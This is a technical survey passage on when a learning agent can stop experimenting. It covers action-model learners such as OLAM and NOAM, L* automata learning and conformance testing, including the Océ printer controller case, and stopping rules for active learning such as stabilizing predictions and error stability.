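The guarantee requires the planner to be right when it finds no state worth visiting. Lamanna and colleagues gave the planner 60 seconds for each search in their experiments, and a search that runs out of time doesn't show that no such state exists.

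The guarantee also applies from the final state, not the initial one. If the room had contained one heavy box and the robot had pushed it down a chute before trying to lift it, OLAM would have stopped with "the box is light" still listed. The model would be accurate for the room as it is now but wrong about the room the robot started in.

### What happened in 23 planning domains

Lamanna and colleagues tested OLAM on 23 standard domains, such as stacking blocks, driving trucks and mixing drinks. They generated ten problems for each domain, with 3 to 241 objects per problem. OLAM worked through them from smallest to largest, starting each time with the model from the previous problem.

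In every domain, OLAM learned all the preconditions in the true model, a recall of 1. In 18 of the 23 domains, it also learned preconditions that weren't in the true model. Its precision, the share of learned preconditions that are real, was therefore below 1 in those domains, and as low as 0.68 in one of them. Like "the box is light", the surplus preconditions were true in every state the agent could reach, so no experiment could refute them.

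Such errors are harmless until the agent moves to a world where the fact can be false. In nine of the 23 domains, OLAM needed two to five problems to learn its model, so it had stopped on the first problem before learning everything. It could learn the rest only from a new set of objects.

Recall for effects was 1 in every domain except Rover, where it was 0.65 for the facts that actions make true and 0.54 for those they make false. Rover violates OLAM's assumption that no action both deletes and adds the same fact. Its three communication actions each delete two facts (that the rover is available and that the radio channel is free) and immediately add them back.

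The domain's actions have 17 positive and 13 negative effects, and the cancelling pairs account for six of each. A model that leaves out only these pairs scores 11/17 (0.65) on positive effects and 7/13 (0.54) on negative ones, the same as OLAM. Leaving them out changes no prediction, because both facts are also preconditions of the communication actions and so are true before and after those actions. The low scores are therefore not a serious failure of the stopping rule. OLAM did not recover the domain as its designers wrote it, but it could still predict what the actions do.

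A different assumption caused a real error. To make OLAM's cautious model less restrictive, Lamanna and colleagues added the assumption that an action can make a fact false only if that fact was one of the action's preconditions. This removed every spurious negative effect from the cautious model in all 23 domains. But the assumption is untrue in the Gold-miner domain, where the model then missed 18% of the real negative effects. It is also untrue in three other domains, but OLAM had observed the exceptional effects there and so missed none of them.

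The proofs also assume that the agent observes every fact without error, that actions are deterministic, and that the agent knows in advance which facts and objects exist. The lamp machine violates the assumption of full observation because the agent can't see the count. After one press that leaves the lamp dark, OLAM would conclude that pressing does not light the lamp, and it would have no reason to press again.

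OLAM's models also require an action to have the same effects whenever it works. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a robot that wipes plates with a sponge. Wiping cleans a plate if the sponge is clean but makes the plate dirtier if the sponge is dirty. No model in OLAM's class can represent this. OLAM's list of confirmed effects only grows, so one wipe with a dirty sponge would add an effect that no later wipe could remove.

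Jewett and colleagues tested OLAM on six domains chosen to include effects of this kind. Its models solved no tasks in five of the domains and 20% of the tasks in the sixth. Because each run was limited to 100 actions, the results show how much the wrong model class can reduce task success, but not that OLAM had stopped by its own rule.

### One model from below and one from above

OLAM's records don't show how much the agent still doesn't know. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) shows this by tracking the two edges of the version space. For preconditions, the pessimistic edge requires everything that was true every time the action worked. The optimistic edge requires only enough to explain the failures, and it may contain several alternatives. For effects, one edge contains the changes the agent has seen, and the other contains everything that has been true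 after every success.

Aineto and Scala build two models from these edges. The sound model approximates the truth from below, permitting only transitions (a state, an action and the resulting state) that every model in the version space permits. The complete model approximates it from above, permitting every transition that at least one model in the version space permits. These models may predict different outcomes for the same action, so the complete model can give an action several possible results.

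If realizability holds and the observations contain no errors, the true model is always in the version space. Every transition of the sound model is then real, and every real transition appears in the complete model. Aineto and Scala say that the version space has converged when only one hypothesis is left for an action's preconditions and one for its effects, and they prove that these hypotheses are the true ones. The agent can check for convergence itself, so convergence is the kind of certificate that finite identification requires.

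This certificate is harder to obtain than OLAM's stopping condition is to meet. In Aineto and Scala's models, an action may also require a fact to be false. After the four attempts in the table, the pessimistic edge requires that the hand is empty, A is on the table, A is light and A is not in the hand. The optimistic edge requires only that the hand is empty and A is on the table. Trying to lift a heavy box would settle whether the box must be light. But no experiment can settle whether A must be out of the hand, because an empty hand never holds A. The edges therefore never meet, even when the remaining models agree about everything that can happen in the room.

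The version space can also become empty, which Aineto and Scala call a collapse. This means some observation was wrong or the true model was never in the class. But an agent can't treat the absence of a collapse as evidence that the class contains the true model, since a class without it may shrink to a single wrong hypothesis long before any observation contradicts that hypothesis.

Even when the sound and complete models differ greatly, an agent can use them to answer some questions. A plan that works in the sound model will work in reality, and a goal that is unreachable in the complete model is unreachable in reality. An agent that only needs to know whether it can reach one goal could stop experimenting as soon as it finds a plan in the sound model or establishes that the goal is unreachable in the complete model.

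A problem that has a solution in reality may have none in a sound learned model. Stern and Juba noted this when they introduced sound models, which they called safe, in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017).

In Aineto and Scala's experiments on four domains, the complete model was generally more accurate early in learning, and the sound model overtook it later. A learner that doesn't choose its own experiments can quickly run out of new evidence. In these experiments, the successful examples came from a planner's solutions to 20 problems per domain, and after the second problem they contained almost nothing new. Aineto and Scala had to add parameters to the actions to make the learning task hard enough. They suggest that an agent should instead aim its experiments at the region between the two models.

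### When conditions involve numbers

OLAM's termination proof requires a finite number of facts. Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, study actions whose preconditions also involve quantities such as fuel or money. Their algorithm, NOAM, learns a safe model and an optimistic one.

Suppose a drone needs at least 3 units of fuel to take off. It has succeeded with 5 and 9 units and failed with 2. NOAM's safe model permits take-off between 5 and 9 units. When take-off depends on several quantities, the safe region is the convex hull of the successes, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.

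Mordoch and colleagues prove that if the true precondition is a set of linear inequalities, no safe precondition can permit points outside the convex hull of the successes. A linear inequality can separate any such point from all the successes. The true precondition might include that inequality, in which case the action would fail at that point. Failures therefore don't enlarge the safe region, however many the agent collects.

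The optimistic model does use failures. It places a boundary between them and the successes, here at 3.5 units, halfway between 2 and 5. This boundary is an estimate, and it wrongly forbids take-off with 3.2 units. Aineto and Scala's complete model never forbids anything that is possible, so the truth must lie between their two models. NOAM's two models don't guarantee this for numeric conditions, so agreement between them would not show that either is correct.

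With numeric values, there may always be another useful experiment. The drone can test 3.5 units, then a value halfway across the remaining gap, and so on. Ten such tests would narrow the gap from 3 units to about 0.003, but no finite number would close it. The drone also has no failed test above 9 units, so it can keep trying larger amounts. Mordoch and colleagues therefore say that no fixed number of observations guarantees perfect precision for the optimistic model. They think a probabilistic guarantee may be possible, but leave it to further research.

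NOAM therefore has no convergence test. It calls an action informative if it can't tell from its records whether the action would work, and it tries informative actions first. When there are none, it picks an action at random and keeps exploring. If it fails to solve a problem, it explores until it has made 100 successful steps or 50,000 failed attempts.

After 80 training problems in each of nine domains, the safe and optimistic models were often still far apart. Three of the domains show how much the difference mattered:

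| Domain | Possible actions permitted, safe model | Possible actions permitted, optimistic model | Test problems solved, safe model | Test problems solved, optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverlog | 52% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Satellite | 7% | 97% | 24% | 71% |
| Pogo | 36% | 93% | 81% | 24% |

In Pogo, a task from the game Minecraft, the optimistic model led to unworkable plans for 76% of the problems, even though almost all the actions it classified as possible were possible (its precision rounds to 1.00). Its small average error did not prevent these failures because a plan fails if a single step fails, and a planner looking for any route to the goal can use the few actions that the model wrongly permits.

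In another Minecraft task, the agent learned the wrong effect for crafting sticks. The action adds four sticks to the inventory, but during training the agent crafted sticks only when it had none, so it learned that the action sets the number of sticks to four. The two rules make the same prediction only when the agent starts with no sticks. The safe model avoided the error by allowing the action only in that case. The optimistic model had no such restriction and made wrong predictions whenever the agent already had sticks.

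### Choosing where each test starts

OLAM's main limitation is that it can test only the states it can reach. An agent with a simulator can avoid this by starting each test from any state it chooses. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Asking the Right Questions*, use such a simulator to learn how another agent's actions work. Each query consists of a starting state and a plan, and the answer gives the number of steps that succeeded and the resulting state.

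Verma and colleagues' algorithm takes two candidate models that differ in one detail and uses a planner to find a query on which they disagree. The answer eliminates at least one of them. If the plan fails before it reaches the point of disagreement, the algorithm checks which precondition was missing. They prove that the process always terminates and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the true one, as long as the class of candidate models contains the true one.

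This kind of elimination needs far fewer queries than there are models. By their count, two actions and five facts allow more than 100 million models. In their tests, the algorithm needed 17 queries for a domain with three actions and 535 for one with ten actions and 100 possible conditions.

The guarantee is weaker when actions have random outcomes. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) extend the method to this case in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*. They prove that it finds the right preconditions and possible outcomes if its vocabulary of facts matches the true one. It finds the right probabilities only in the limit, as the number of repetitions grows, and only if there is some state in which the observer can tell the outcomes apart.

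Even the result about possible outcomes must depend on every outcome having occurred during the tests. The experiments ran each policy only five times, so they could have missed an outcome, as with the coin that had only ever landed tails.

### Stopping when the budget runs out

Recent systems that relax OLAM's assumptions tend to drop its stopping rule as well. OHCAM, an algorithm by Jewett and colleagues, handles both conditional effects and faulty observations. A strict version space can lose the true model after one faulty observation, so OHCAM never eliminates a hypothesis. Instead, it multiplies a hypothesis's score by a fixed number between 0 and 1 after each wrong prediction. OHCAM starts with the simplest hypotheses, such as "this action always makes the fact true", and adds conditions only when the observations require them.

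This makes the algorithm much more robust, but it also means that the agent never eliminates all but one hypothesis. OHCAM chooses actions on which its leading hypotheses disagree, stops after a fixed number of actions, and returns the best-scoring hypothesis. Jewett and colleagues prove that its search finds the best-scoring hypothesis for the observations so far, but not that this hypothesis describes the environment accurately. With 100 actions per domain, its models solved between 70% and 100% of the tasks in the six domains where OLAM did badly. On a real robot arm, where about 5% of observations were faulty, 250 actions were enough to learn a model that solved every test task.

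Other explorers act at random when they can't find a useful experiment. *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* (2025) builds on GLIB, which repeatedly picks a situation it has not yet visited and tries to plan a route there. If GLIB finds no plan after a set number of attempts, it takes a random action, whereas OLAM would stop. Random actions waste steps if the model is already right, but they may expose a mistake if the model is wrong about what is reachable.

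OLAM also has to be given the relevant facts in advance. *SkillWrapper* (2025) instead has a robot invent the facts it uses to describe its skills. The robot looks for pairs of experiences that its current vocabulary can't distinguish, and adds facts that distinguish them. Once it has resolved every pair it has found, its model is guaranteed to match the outcomes it has observed, but is guaranteed to match other outcomes only in the limit.

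*Tycho* (2026) holds that an agent often doesn't need a unique model. It writes programs that model the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents have to work out the rules by playing. It treats two candidate programs as equivalent if every way of playing would produce the same available actions, outcomes and number of scored moves under both. The agent then needs to rule out only the candidates that would affect its score. A finite history can still leave several of these, in which case the agent can settle for a model that is correct along its planned route.

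## Stopping when tests find no counterexample

OLAM's guarantee requires an agent that can observe every relevant fact. Active automata learning, which builds models of machines by experimenting on them, allows part of the machine's state to be hidden. The learner records results in a table, which can stop changing while the model is still wrong. The learner then needs a counterexample, an input sequence on which the model and the machine give different outputs. If it finds none, what it can conclude depends on how it chose its tests.

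### Output queries and equivalence queries

The machines in this field are usually Mealy machines, which have finitely many states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. The lamp machine is a Mealy machine with the outputs "dark" and "flash". The learner knows which inputs exist but sees only the outputs.

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the scheme that most algorithms follow, in which the learner asks two kinds of question. In an output query, also called a membership query, the learner asks how the machine responds to a given input sequence from its initial state. If the learner can reset the machine, it can answer this question by trying the sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether its hypothesis is correct. Only a teacher who knows the true machine can answer this, either by confirming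 the hypothesis or by returning a counterexample.

Angluin's algorithm, L*, stores its results in an observation table. Each row stands for an input sequence to run first (a history), and each column for a sequence to run next (a test). The entry is the last output. If two rows have the same entries, no test in the table can tell the two histories apart, so L* treats them as leading to the same state. The table is a finite part of the infinite table of histories and tests that Singh, James and Rudary identify with the system itself.

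The upper rows are the sequences that L* uses to represent states. The lower rows extend each of these by one input. Vaandrager (2017), in *Model Learning*, gives the two properties that the table needs before L* can build a hypothesis:

- The table is closed if every lower row matches some upper row. If one doesn't, L* has found a new state, and it moves that row to the upper part.
- The table is consistent if any two upper rows that match still match after the same further input. If they don't, the two histories led to different states, and L* adds a column that separates them.

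The hypothesis then has one state for each distinct upper row, and the lower rows show where each input leads.

### L* on the lamp machine

Suppose k = 3. L* starts with one upper row, for the empty sequence, and the columns "press" and "wait". Filling in the table takes six output queries, none longer than two inputs, and the lamp stays dark in all of them. All the rows are identical, so the table is closed and consistent. The resulting hypothesis has one state, in which the lamp never flashes.

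If k had been 2, one of the six queries would have produced a flash. The row for "one press" would then have matched no upper row, and L* would have added a second state without any help. But the first table is the same for every k of 3 or more and for a broken lamp. L* has no more output queries to make, so by its own standard its table is finished after six short queries.

The teacher now rejects the hypothesis and returns three presses as a counterexample. L* adds this sequence and its shorter beginnings to the upper rows. The rows for "no input" and "one press" have the same entries, but one press later they differ: after one press the next press leaves the lamp dark, and after two presses the next one makes it flash. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds the column "press twice". The upper rows become:

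| Inputs so far | Then press | Then wait | Then press twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| One press | Dark | Dark | Flash |
| Two presses | Flash | Dark | Dark |
| Three presses | Dark | Dark | Dark |

Each of the five lower rows matches one of these. The table is closed and consistent again, now with three distinct rows, and the teacher confirms the three-state hypothesis.

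### What the teacher contributes

With a reliable teacher, L* always ends with the correct machine. Histories that lead to the same true state have the same row, so the number of distinct rows can't exceed the number of true states. Each counterexample adds at least one distinct row, so L* builds at most n hypotheses for a machine with n states. But only the teacher's confirmation shows that the last hypothesis is correct, because the table was also closed and consistent for every wrong hypothesis before it.

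The teacher's counterexamples also make learning fast. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considers machines that accept exactly one sequence of n zeros and ones, like a door with a binary code. A learner that can try codes and ask whether its hypothesis is exactly right, but gets only yes or no answers, needs at least 2^n − 1 questions in the worst case. For n = 20 that is more than a million questions, although the machine has only 22 states. With a teacher who gives counterexamples, the learner can propose that no code opens the door, and the teacher must reply with the correct code because it is the only counterexample.

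An agent alone with its environment has to replace the teacher with tests of its own.

### Testing on random samples

Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* also shows how random samples can stand in for equivalence queries. The learner draws input sequences from some probability distribution and compares the machine's outputs with those of its hypothesis. Any difference is a counterexample. If there is none among

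(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

samples, rounded up, the learner accepts its i-th hypothesis and stops.

If a hypothesis is wrong on at least a fraction ε of sequences, it passes this many tests with probability at most δ/2^i. These bounds (δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on) add up to at most δ, so the risk of ever accepting such a hypothesis is at most δ, however many the learner tries. The formula is the one for a quiet spell with an extra term, i ln 2, that accounts for the repeated attempts.

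For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first hypothesis needs 369 samples, the second 439 and the tenth 993. With these sample sizes, at most 5% of runs end with a hypothesis that is wrong on 1% or more of sequences from that distribution.

This guarantee may be much weaker than the learner wants. Suppose each sample is a sequence of 20 fair coin tosses between "press" and "wait", and the lamp has k = 20. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences makes it flash, so the hypothesis "it never flashes" passes 369 tests more than 99.9% of the time. Passing is the correct result under this distribution, since the hypothesis has an error rate of about one in a million. But for someone who presses 99% of the time, the hypothesis is wrong on about 82% of 20-step sequences.

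The same guarantee covers a learner that doesn't know the door code. For a 20-digit code, about 3,400 samples are enough. By then the learner has very probably seen every code that comes up more than 0.5% of the time. If no code it has seen opened the door, it can guess any code it hasn't seen. The guess is almost certainly not the true code, but both codes are so rare that the learner's hypothesis is wrong on at most 1% of samples.

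Vaandrager calls Angluin's result elegant but unrealistic for systems that respond to their surroundings, because their inputs usually have no fixed distribution. The surroundings determine the inputs, and the surroundings may change. Logs of past use could supply a starting distribution, but an agent that acts on its model may produce inputs quite different from those logged.

### Testing against every machine of a limited size

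Conformance testing replaces the distribution with an assumption about the machine. Testers choose a fault domain, the set of machines they consider possible, and look for a finite set of tests that would fail every machine in it that behaves differently from the hypothesis. The fault domain corresponds to the model class. If realizability holds, meaning that the fault domain contains the real machine, passing all the tests proves the hypothesis correct.

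The traditional fault domain limits the number of states. If the hypothesis has n states, the tester assumes that the true machine has at most n + x. Researchers call a set of tests that is sufficient under this assumption k-complete, where their k is the number of extra states, x. (The letter k here continues to mean the lamp's count.) The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s, builds such a set by joining three pieces:

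1. A short sequence that leads to one of the hypothesis's states.
2. Any sequence of up to x + 1 inputs.
3. A sequence whose outputs help to distinguish the hypothesis's states from one another.

The tester runs every combination. For the hypothesis "it never flashes", the first and third pieces are empty, because the hypothesis has only one state. If the true machine has at most three states, x is 2, and the tests are the eight sequences of three inputs. These are enough because any state of a three-state machine is at most two inputs from the start, so a third input can expose a state that can flash. On the lamp with k = 3, the test with three presses fails. By the same reasoning, for k = 20 the tester needs all 1,048,576 sequences of twenty inputs.

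Twenty presses were enough when the agent knew it had a lamp machine with k of at most 20. The other million or so sequences are needed when the agent must allow for every possible machine with 20 states, including ones that flash only after a secret code.

Confirming the correct three-state hypothesis takes only four tests if the tester can assume that there are no extra states. One test is five presses in a row. The other three start with zero, one or two presses, followed by a wait and then two presses. L* has already run all four while filling its final table. So if the learner knows that the machine has at most three states, its stable table proves that the hypothesis is correct, and the learner needs no teacher. Each extra state that the tester allows for doubles the number of tests, so allowing for up to 20 states takes 524,288 tests.

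Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of inputs, so the number of tests grows faster when there are more inputs. Vaandrager explains that, for this reason, forming a new hypothesis is comparatively easy but checking it quickly becomes the bottleneck.

The assumption is also hard to defend. *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse, 2024) argues that someone who can't look inside a system has no sensible basis for assuming that it has only a few extra states. One more yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Chow thought a limit was reasonable after "adequate effort in analyzing the specification", but this assumes that the tester knows the design.

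### Extra states close to familiar ones

Vaandrager and colleagues propose a different assumption, based on a set A of common scenarios, such as the normal steps for opening a secure connection. The true machine may have any number of extra states, as long as a tester can reach each one by following a scenario from A and then giving at most a few arbitrary inputs. Tests that are sufficient under this assumption are called k-A-complete, where k is now the maximum number of arbitrary inputs.

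This allows far larger machines. One model of an internet server has 55 states and 13 inputs. If two arbitrary inputs are allowed after each scenario, the fault domain includes machines with up to 9,309 states. Vaandrager and colleagues prove that the W-method's tests for two extra states already cover this whole domain, so the stronger guarantee requires no more tests.

Some methods that require less testing don't have this property. For a two-state turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin, one such method produces five tests that detect every faulty machine with up to three states. A faulty turnstile with five states passes all five tests, even though it gives a wrong output on the sequence coin, push, coin, push. Each of its extra states is only one input away from a common scenario.

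To see whether the assumption is realistic, Vaandrager and colleagues examined 261 models of software for four security protocols. In 252 of them, every state was within three inputs of a common scenario. The other nine described faulty software, and tests to a depth of three would have detected the faults. This is encouraging, but the models came from automata learning. A learner would be most likely to miss states far from any common scenario, so the sample may be biased in favour of the assumption. Vaandrager and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be wrong, and do not expect the result to hold for every kind of software. In control software, for example, an early choice may affect the outputs only much later.

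The lamp machine shows how the assumption can fail. With k = 20, the last state is nineteen presses from the start, so a tester whose only scenario is "switch the machine on" would have to test to a depth of nineteen, which again means a million sequences.

### The Océ printer controller

A project at Océ, a Dutch printer manufacturer, shows how long a wrong hypothesis can pass tests. The target was the Engine Status Manager, a program that moves a printer between states such as sleep, standby and running. It had been in use for ten years and was well documented. In *Applying Automata Learning to Complex Industrial Software*, Smeenk (2012) connected the program, with 82 possible inputs, to LearnLib, a library of automata learning algorithms.

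Testing all of the about 300 billion sequences of six inputs would have taken 48 years at five milliseconds each, and most states in the learned model were 15 to 23 inputs from the start. Smeenk therefore had the tester go to a random state of the current hypothesis and continue with random inputs. One wrong hypothesis passed about 36 million of these tests, over more than two days, before the tester found a counterexample.

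After watching several runs, Smeenk adopted a stopping rule: if the last counterexample took n tests to find, stop after 10n tests without another. The rule allows more tests when the last counterexample was harder to find, but the next one may be much rarer. Suppose the last one took 1,000 tests and the next has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in any test. The rule then has about a 90% chance of stopping, after 10,000 tests, without finding it.

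The rule did work on a small part of the program, with 16 inputs and 34 states. Smeenk compared five ways of choosing tests, learned the model 250 times with each, and got the correct model every time. With the basic method, the learner needed an average of 24,001 tests to find its counterexamples and ran another 255,748 that found nothing. Drawing each test from a small group of related inputs reduced the 24,001 to 116. It did not reduce the number of tests that found nothing, because the rule required at least 100,000 for each of four groups.

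On the full program, the learner ran for 287 hours and used 131 million tests and 84 million output queries. It produced a model with 4,252 states, which was still wrong. Smeenk found further counterexamples when verifying it and attributed the failure to lack of time.

The project later succeeded. Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) report in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software* that none of the existing conformance testing methods they tried had worked. They used adaptive sequences, in which each input depends on the outputs so far, to identify a state with about three tests on average. They learned a model with 77 inputs and 3,410 states, using around 60 million queries in total.

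To check this model, Smeenk and colleagues built a second one directly from the program's code and showed that the two were equivalent. That comparison is the reason to believe the learned model is correct, but it required access to the true environment, which an agent relying on an internal criterion does not have.

### Recent work on prior knowledge and testing effort

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of tests without weakening the guarantee, if it is correct. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) studies systems in which an error is followed only by more errors, as when a network connection has closed. The learner can end each test at the first error. If it also has a list of input sequences certain to cause errors, it can stop just before the error. For a simplified security protocol, this reduces a set of seven tests to one test of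 two inputs.

Kruger and colleagues prove that the shorter tests are as conclusive as the original ones for systems that fit these assumptions. In their experiments, strong knowledge of this kind made learning faster by orders of magnitude, and limited knowledge by about one order of magnitude. But if the list is wrong, the learner may never try a sequence that the system accepts but should reject, which could be the most important fault in a security protocol. Kruger and colleagues therefore mix the shortened tests with tests that ignore the list when the list may contain mistakes.

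Published query counts often leave out the tests needed to decide when to stop. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on simulations of 77 known machines. Their tester can generate tests forever, so they ended each run once the hypothesis was equivalent to the known machine. They explain that any number of further tests on a correct hypothesis would be arbitrary. An agent in an unknown environment has to choose such a number. When researchers learned a model of a real server for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, they spent about half of the two days testing the final hypothesis.

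Even when the correct model was used to decide when to stop, learning was often incomplete. Pellen and colleagues set limits of up to 100 million steps for the slowest machines. They completely learned only 32 of the 65 machines in which they found at least one fault.

They suggest that finding faults may be a better goal than learning a complete model. In black-box checking, the learner compares each hypothesis with a list of requirements. If the hypothesis violates one, the learner tries the violating sequence on the real system. If the system also violates the requirement, the learner has found a fault. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample that the learner uses to improve the hypothesis. For the 118 faults in machines that they could learn completely, black-box checking took an average of 4,047 queries per fault, compared with 251,733 for learning the whole model first.

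The requirements did little to help the learner finish its model. On 43 machines that met at least one requirement, black-box checking used 99% as many queries as ordinary learning to reach the final model. A learner with a wrong model can still find a real fault and confirm it with a single experiment, but no single experiment can confirm that a model has no errors left.

### Learning without a reset

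These methods start every test from the same initial state, so they need a way to reset the environment. The lamp machine's "wait" input does this. Many environments have no reset, so an agent has to work out which state the environment is in before it can interpret an experiment.

In 1993 the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire solved this problem with homing sequences. A homing sequence is a fixed series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine is in afterwards. Suppose the lamp with k = 3 has no "wait" input. Two presses then form a homing sequence:

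| Outputs of the two presses | Count afterwards |
|---|---|
| Dark, dark | 2 |
| Dark, flash | 0 |
| Flash, dark | 1 |

The agent can recognise its state even though it doesn't choose it. Rivest and Schapire's algorithm runs a separate copy of L* for each pattern of outputs, and each copy treats every appearance of its pattern as a reset to one particular state.

At first the agent doesn't know which sequences have this property, so it guesses and corrects itself. If it tries a single press, a dark lamp could mean a count of 1 or 2. The next press then sometimes produces a flash and sometimes doesn't, although the agent believes it is starting from the same state each time. Once it has seen both results, it knows its sequence is too short and extends it.

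Rivest and Schapire's general algorithm still relies on a teacher for counterexamples, and it requires an environment where the agent can always return to states it has left. By design, the printer program has three groups of states that it cannot leave until someone turns off the power. An agent that could not reset the program could test only the states in one of these groups after entering it.

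## Stopping when a classifier's predictions settle

Smeenk's learner could run millions of tests on the printer program because the program itself supplied the answers. When a person has to supply every answer, testing a model can cost as much as training it. This is the usual situation in pool-based active learning, which trains classifiers, models that sort examples into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". The learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and works in rounds:

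1. A person labels a few examples picked at random.
2. The learner trains a classifier on all the labels so far.
3. It picks the examples whose labels should help most, usually those the classifier is least sure about.
4. The person labels these, and the learner returns to step 2.

A learner that chooses which points to label can need far fewer labels. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* considers points on a line that are negative to the left of an unknown boundary and positive to the right. If a learner that labels points at random needs a million labels, one that always asks about the middle of the remaining gap needs about 20.

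The learner still has to decide when more labels are pointless. It could check its accuracy on a separate labelled set, but *Stopping Active Learning based on Predicted Change of F Measure* (2019) points out that labelling a large enough set defeats the purpose of active learning, which is to reduce labelling. Most stopping rules therefore use only the labels the learner already has, the unlabelled pool and the classifier.

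### Accuracy, confidence and stability

Ishibashi and Hino (2021), in *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability*, sort these rules into three kinds:

- Accuracy-based rules estimate the classifier's error. One such rule stops when the classifier gets at least 90% of the newest batch right before training on it. The learner chose that batch because it was difficult, so it isn't a fair sample.
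- Confidence-based rules stop when the classifier is sure about the examples that remain. A support vector machine, for example, draws a boundary with a margin on each side, and the learner can stop when no unlabelled example lies inside the margin.
- Stability-based rules compare the classifier before and after new labels arrive, and stop when the difference is small.

Many researchers instead stop labelling when a fixed budget runs out, as in most of the experiments that *The Speed-up Factor* (2026) lists.

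### Stabilizing predictions

The best-known stability rule comes from *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker, 2014; first published in 2009). Before labelling begins, the learner sets aside a random "stop set" of 2,000 examples that don't need labels. After each round, the old and new classifiers predict labels for the stop set, and the learner measures how well they agree.

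The percentage of matching predictions is a poor measure because two classifiers that rarely predict "spam" will agree most of the time by chance. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two successive spam filters make these predictions:

| | New filter: spam | New filter: not spam | Total |
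|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter: spam | 195 | 5 | 200 |
| Old filter: not spam | 5 | 1,795 | 1,800 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

They agree on 1,990 of 2,000 messages, or 99.5%. Each labels 10% of messages as spam, so by chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.995 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.972.

The learner stops when kappa, averaged over the three most recent pairs of successive classifiers, reaches 0.99. The filters in the table would reach that level only if they disagreed on at most three messages. If half of all messages were spam, they could disagree on ten and still reach it. Averaging over three pairs guards against stopping because two successive classifiers happen to agree just before a large change.

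Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker tested the rule on text classification and on finding names of proteins, DNA and cell types in biology articles. They measured performance with the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of predicted positives that are real) and recall (the share of real positives that the classifier finds). On average, the rule stopped after 2,152 labels with an F-measure of 81.7, while training on all of the roughly 28,500 labels gave 81.3. Its largest shortfall on any task was about two points. Some rival rules failed badly, including one that stopped after 181 labels on a collection of newsgroup posts, with an F-measure of 18.

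These results also suggest that the learner seldom missed anything large in these collections, since a classifier trained on every label would otherwise have done much better. But the learner could not have found this out from the stop set. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker write of the predictions on that set, "We won't know if the predictions are correct or not".

### What agreement between successive models bounds

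*Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Grothendieck, 2015) proves that if the kappa agreement between two successive classifiers exceeds T, their F-measures on the stop set differ by at most 4(1 − T)/T. For T = 0.99, this bound is about four points out of 100.

Let a be the number of examples that both classifiers label positive, and m the number that they label differently.

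1. High kappa means few disagreements. If one classifier's predictions were the truth, the other's F-measure would be 2a/(2a + m), and this is never less than kappa when kappa is positive. So if kappa exceeds T, m is less than 2a(1 − T)/T.
2. Few disagreements mean a small change. Whatever the true labels are, m disagreements can change the F-measure by at most 2m/D. Here D is the number of examples that the new classifier calls positive plus the number that really are positive.
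3. D is at least a, because the new classifier calls at least a examples positive. The change is therefore at most 4(1 − T)/T.

If every example that both classifiers call positive really is positive, D is at least 2a and the bound halves to about two points.

The true labels affect only the second step, where the proof allows for the worst case, so the result holds even if both classifiers are poor. Suppose both filters flag the same 200 messages, all of them spam, and miss the same 300 spam messages of a new kind. Their kappa is 1, and both have an F-measure of only 57.

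The theorem also covers only one round at a time. The F-measure could rise by three points in each of the next ten rounds without contradicting the theorem, and an agent that stopped now would miss that 30-point gain.

The stop set must also be a random sample of the examples the classifier will be used on. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) found that the choice of stop set can greatly change when learning stops. The examples left in the pool are a poor choice because the learner has been removing the hard ones. With random stop sets, stopping when predictions stabilized required far fewer labels than confidence-based rules and produced better classifiers.

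The size of the stop set also affects how precisely kappa can be estimated. In Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker's experiments, 2,000 examples were enough for a typical standard error of about 0.005. When positives are very rare, chance agreement is close to 1 and the estimate becomes much noisier. Bloodgood and Grothendieck recommend a larger stop set in such cases and advise against using the method in extreme ones.

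### Error stability

Kappa applies only to classifiers, but Ishibashi and Hino's criterion, error stability, also applies to Bayesian models that predict quantities. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over possible models, called the posterior, and updates it after each label. If a new label barely changes the posterior, the expected error on new examples can't have changed much either.

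Ishibashi and Hino make this precise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They prove that the expected error changes by at most r times the range of possible errors. Their formula for r is equivalent to

(1 + r) ln(1 + r) − r = D.

The error can change by at most 14.5% of its range if D is 0.01, and by at most 1.4% if D is 0.0001. The proof uses a standard inequality that limits how far an average can differ between two distributions, and applies it to the multiple of the error that gives the tightest limit.

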